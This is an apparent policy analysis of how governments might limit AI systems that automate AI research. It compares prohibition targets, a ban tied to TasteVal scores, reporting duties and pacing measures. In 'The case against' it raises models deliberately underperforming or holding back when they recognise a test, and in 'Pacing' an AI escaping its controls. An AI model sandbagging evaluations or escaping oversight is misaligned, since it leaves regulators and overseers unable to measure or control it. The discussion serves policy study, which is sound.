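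Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic instead commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what it intends to achieve in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. This is one of the milder consequences attached to such a threshold, although Anthropic is the company closest to its own.

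METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google DeepMind among twelve companies with published safety policies. DeepMind's September 2025 framework has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI at roughly the same total cost. The framework puts no number on "substantially", but the automation level is unusually concrete because Google could test it by giving a model a real team's work and comparing the costs.

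| Text | What it names | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls | Arrangement |
| Sanders and Casar bill, precursor traits | Capacity to modify its own functions | Ability |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Limits on capability growth or inputs, and required human oversight | Outcome and arrangement |
| OpenAI, High | Usefulness equal to a strong engineering assistant | Ability |
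| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Ability or outcome |
| Anthropic | Two years of AI progress in one | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress, or full automation of a team's work | Outcome or ability |

None of these texts singles out research taste. It comes in only as part of something larger, such as a superhuman research scientist.

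### Five possible targets

A prohibition could target one component of research, the whole self-improvement loop, or the loop's effect. The table compares five targets on the criteria that matter to a lawmaker.

| Target | Would stopping it stop the loop? | Can anyone measure it today? | Have models or companies passed it? | What else would it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | Largely | Yes, though models have outgrown many tests | Yes | Ordinary programming tools |
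| Experimental taste | It would limit the loop | Roughly, and only in small experiments | Yes | Help with experiments in other fields |
| Idea generation and problem selection | Not by itself, since people can supply direction | No | Nobody knows | Brainstorming and planning |
| A loop without human direction | It would stop full automation only | Partly, from company records | Not at the large AI companies, on published evidence | Very little |
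| Measured acceleration | Yes, if enforced in time | Roughly, with the company's help | Probably, if the limit is twofold | Fast progress of every kind |

The 100-day project from the growth models shows why banning AI from a single component would limit the self-improvement loop without ending it. If the law reserved judgement for humans, automated coding could make research at most twice as fast, unless the company bought more chips to shorten the wait for experiments. With coding reserved for humans instead, the gain would also be at most twofold, and smaller in practice because AI can't remove the wait.

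**Coding ability.** A ban on this ability would severely disrupt self-improvement, because agents that can't write code can't run their own experiments. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the same skill lets people build websites, analyse hospital data and fix security flaws. To undo the automation of coding, a government would have to take widely used products off the market. It could instead forbid AI companies from using coding models on their own research, but that would restrict one use of the ability, not the ability itself.

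**Idea generation and problem selection.** No published test measures how well AI chooses research problems, and experts often disagree about which proposals are good, so an inspector would struggle to judge whether an AI had this ability. Banning AI from this work might also do little to slow a company, because choosing directions takes so little of researchers' time that the company could leave it all to people and still speed up its research greatly.

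A ban on AI research loops that run without human direction is the easiest to justify, because it would forbid little that people now rely on. The difficulty is defining how much human direction is enough. Suppose a law required a person to approve every experiment, and a company ran 1,000 agents that each launched 24 experiments a day. At ten minutes per approval, the company would need about 500 people working eight-hour days. At ten seconds per approval, it would need only eight or nine, but they would hardly be directing the research.

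The rule's force therefore depends on how much human time it requires. If people must spend a tenth of the time that a project used to take, the project can't go more than ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. A minimum level of human involvement thus limits the speed of research, and a regulator could tighten the limit by raising the minimum. In a March paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues list such a minimum among the decisions policymakers may face. They suggest records that would help check whether it is met, including how researchers spend their time, which actions AI systems may take without permission, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions.

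**Measured acceleration.** A limit on the pace of progress would catch every route to self-improvement, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose a regulator had capped Anthropic's progress at its pace before October 2025, about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At its recent pace of 29 points a year, Anthropic would use up a year's allowance in about six months.

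However, the measurement comes late and is uncertain. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimate still had a wide range. A company near its limit could also hold back its best scores or improve in ways that the index doesn't cover.

Limits on inputs are easier to check, because people can count chips and meter electricity. But a limit would have to be severe to cancel out what AI already contributes. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with a fourfold uplift would have to cut its experiment compute to about 18 per cent to bring algorithmic research back to its old speed. Freezing the number of chips would leave research more than twice as fast as it was without AI. A smaller cut would be enough if compute and labour are poor substitutes, which is unsettled.

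### A ban on models that match experts on TasteVal

Experimental taste is the only kind of judgement with a usable test, so a ban could in principle target it. For example, a law could forbid companies to deploy any model with a compute multiplier of 1 or more on TasteVal, meaning that it at least matches the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general release, scored 2.30, so Anthropic would have to withdraw it when the law took effect.

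The law would be hard to apply to the models that scored just below Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.0 all scored above 1, but their margins of error include 1. If the law went by the score alone, it would cover all four models. If it required 95 per cent confidence, it would cover only Opus 5.5, and a company could avoid coverage by making its results noisier.

Whether a model is legal would also depend on how people use it. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 when set to think briefly and 1.29 at its maximum setting, so it would be legal at the first setting and illegal at the second. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 and would be legal. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose about 1.38-fold. The same gain would raise Opus 4.8 to 1.16, so a customer could make a legal model illegal by changing its instructions. If the law used the performance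 multiplier instead, Opus 4.8 would already exceed the limit, at 1.01.

Lawmakers could avoid withdrawing current products by setting a higher threshold, say ten times the best expert. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a new model would pass that threshold about six months after Opus 5.5. At the pace before GPT-5.2, it would take about two and a half years. If a law had a long lead time, models could pass the threshold before it took effect. Doubling every three months for 18 months would increase the multiplier 64-fold, though so short a trend shouldn't be expected to continue that long.

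A ban would have the least effect on models that people can download. The best of these trail the leading models by some months, so one may soon match the experts too. No company can recall weights that are already on other people's computers.

### The case for targeting judgement

The main reason to focus a prohibition on judgement comes from the growth models. A shortage of experiments limits the gain from faster coding in these models, and better judgement eases that shortage. In the AI Futures Model with the TasteVal trend, improving research taste alone sustained an acceleration in 88 per cent of simulations.

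A limit on judgement would also allow more useful work than a limit on coding. Programmers could keep using coding assistants, and AI companies could keep using agents to write and run experiments that people had designed. Anthropic's staff would lose some of the help they have now but would not go back to writing all their code by hand.

It would also keep knowledgeable people in the process. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They worry that researchers who stop doing hands-on work will lose the understanding they need to catch errors, while AI produces more work to check. People who still had to design experiments and interpret results would be more likely to notice errors.

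A government could afford the testing. Six attempts by Opus 5.5 at each of TasteVal's eight tasks would cost about $13,500. Collecting 24 new human attempts, at the average price Jaffe and Sherburn paid, would cost about $220,000. A regulator could commission new secret tasks every year.

Noise may also matter less than it seems. If other models' results vary as much as those of Opus 5.5, a model exactly as good as the experts would usually score between about 0.5 and 2. At the recent pace, a twofold error amounts to three months of progress, and a warning that came three months early or late could still be useful. If progress went back to its slower pace, the same error would amount to more than a year.

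### The case against

These results cover eight small tasks, each on a single GPU, with quick, clean scores and problems that people chose. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A law based on the original version would class the model as better than the experts, but one based on the version with hidden scoring might not cover it. Nobody knows which version better predicts how much a model helps on a training run that costs millions of dollars.

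A low score can also be deliberate, so a test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result doesn't prove that it lacks one. A company facing a ban could train its public model to do badly at designing AI experiments, or to refuse, and keep a better version for its own staff. A model that recognises a test might also hold back without being told to. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 already refused one of the eight tasks. A regulator would have to decide whether a refusal counts as a pass. If it does, companies can avoid the ban by training models to refuse, but if it doesn't, a model could be banned because of a safety precaution.

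Judgement is also hard to separate from general ability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best public model gained 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, a cap on experimental taste would soon also cap everything else the index measures, including mathematics and programming, unless companies learned to remove one skill without harming the rest. Kokotajlo likewise expects coding and taste to improve together.

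The most serious objection to banning AI judgement is that the self-improvement loop may not need it. People were choosing the problems while Anthropic's pace doubled, and in the weak-to-strong project agents could make up for weak judgement by trying many ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops to the software loop, in which more capable products bring in money for more chips, and these don't need AI judgement either. A company could obey the ban by having its best researchers choose the direction, and each gain could still help pay for the next.

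The case for a ban on judgement is therefore weaker than the case for monitoring it. Based on the growth models, experimental taste is a good warning sign, but errors in measuring it do more harm if they lead to a ban. A noisy test that wrongly triggers an inspection wastes some of a company's staff time, whereas one that wrongly triggers a ban deprives customers of a product and may land the company in court.

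Rules on the loop itself have a different weakness, because there is no agreed way to recognise such a loop. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to an earlier proposal for federal rules, which left CAISI to develop an evaluation method for recursive self-improvement later, with the firms it would be measuring. The Institute compared the problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A requirement for human review depends less on a test for self-improvement, because an inspector can check who approved a training run without knowing how strong the feedback is.

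### Making automated research visible

All of these rules depend on information that mostly only the companies have. In September, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments require companies to report on automated research in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. They argue that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report.

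Some of the figures would help to estimate whether a self-sustaining acceleration is likely. Companies would report how they split research spending between staff, experiment compute and inference compute for AI researchers, which economists need to know to estimate the return to research. Companies would also report how much they are held back by shortages of compute or data, slow training runs and tasks that AI can't do.

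Other figures would show whether an acceleration had begun, such as the share of research contributions made by AI and the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. A third set concerns control, including how a company decides to give AI systems a larger role in its research, which important decisions they take part in, who oversees them, and what has gone wrong.

In their March paper, Chan and colleagues advise against relying on any single measure. AI making more of the important decisions may be fine, but it is a serious concern if defects in its work are also rising. They suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish only industry totals. This would partly address the concern about helping competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. But with only a few leading companies, each could subtract its own figures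 from the total and learn a lot about the others.

Reports from companies would still need checking. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test models before internal use, or work permanently inside certain companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants. Chan and colleagues think the stricter requirements make most sense for companies whose AI systems lead in research ability or pass some threshold. A TasteVal threshold of 1 would be unworkable as a ban, but it could reasonably be used to decide which companies get an inspector.

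### Pacing automated research

Besides a cap on capability growth, the same September paper describes other ways to slow research. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, such as close monitoring of automated research, or on consulting more people outside the company. They could also require companies to run some automated research on isolated networks, so that an AI system that escapes its controls can't reach the outside world.

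A cap on capabilities would have to cover more than new models. On Anthropic's kernel task, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the speed-up that Opus 4.6 achieved, with no change to the model. If inspectors tested only when a company finished training a model, they would miss such gains. They would need to test the whole system that researchers use, and retest it as the software around the model improved.

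The paper also proposes ordering a data centre to pause its research workloads. This could stop agents' experiments while customers kept using the company's models. Officials would not have to prove that a model had passed any threshold of research taste, but they would have to tell research jobs from ordinary ones. That could be hard, because the same model on the same kind of chip may serve a customer one minute and a researcher the next. The data centre's operator might not know which jobs were research, so the order would depend on accurate records from the AI company.

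A government could also base each company's limit on the risk it poses, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes. A company with a strong argument that its models were safe could advance faster, which would give companies a reason to choose safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. The group would favour this system if a government implemented it well. But estimates of risk are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it more easily than a simple cap on compute or capabilities. A cap is cruder, but outsiders can more easily see whether officials are applying it fairly.

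AI companies have reason to want common rules, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A domestic rule doesn't bind developers in other countries, just as one company's voluntary promise doesn't bind its competitors. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends moving from American to international pacing as early as possible, and Chan and colleagues call for research into how to verify international agreements.

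Regulators need these powers before a model passes the test, because the step from there to an enormous automated workforce could be too short for them to write rules in time. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

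The SAFE AI Act draft deals with this only in part. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, but that most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill this month, those measures would start in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
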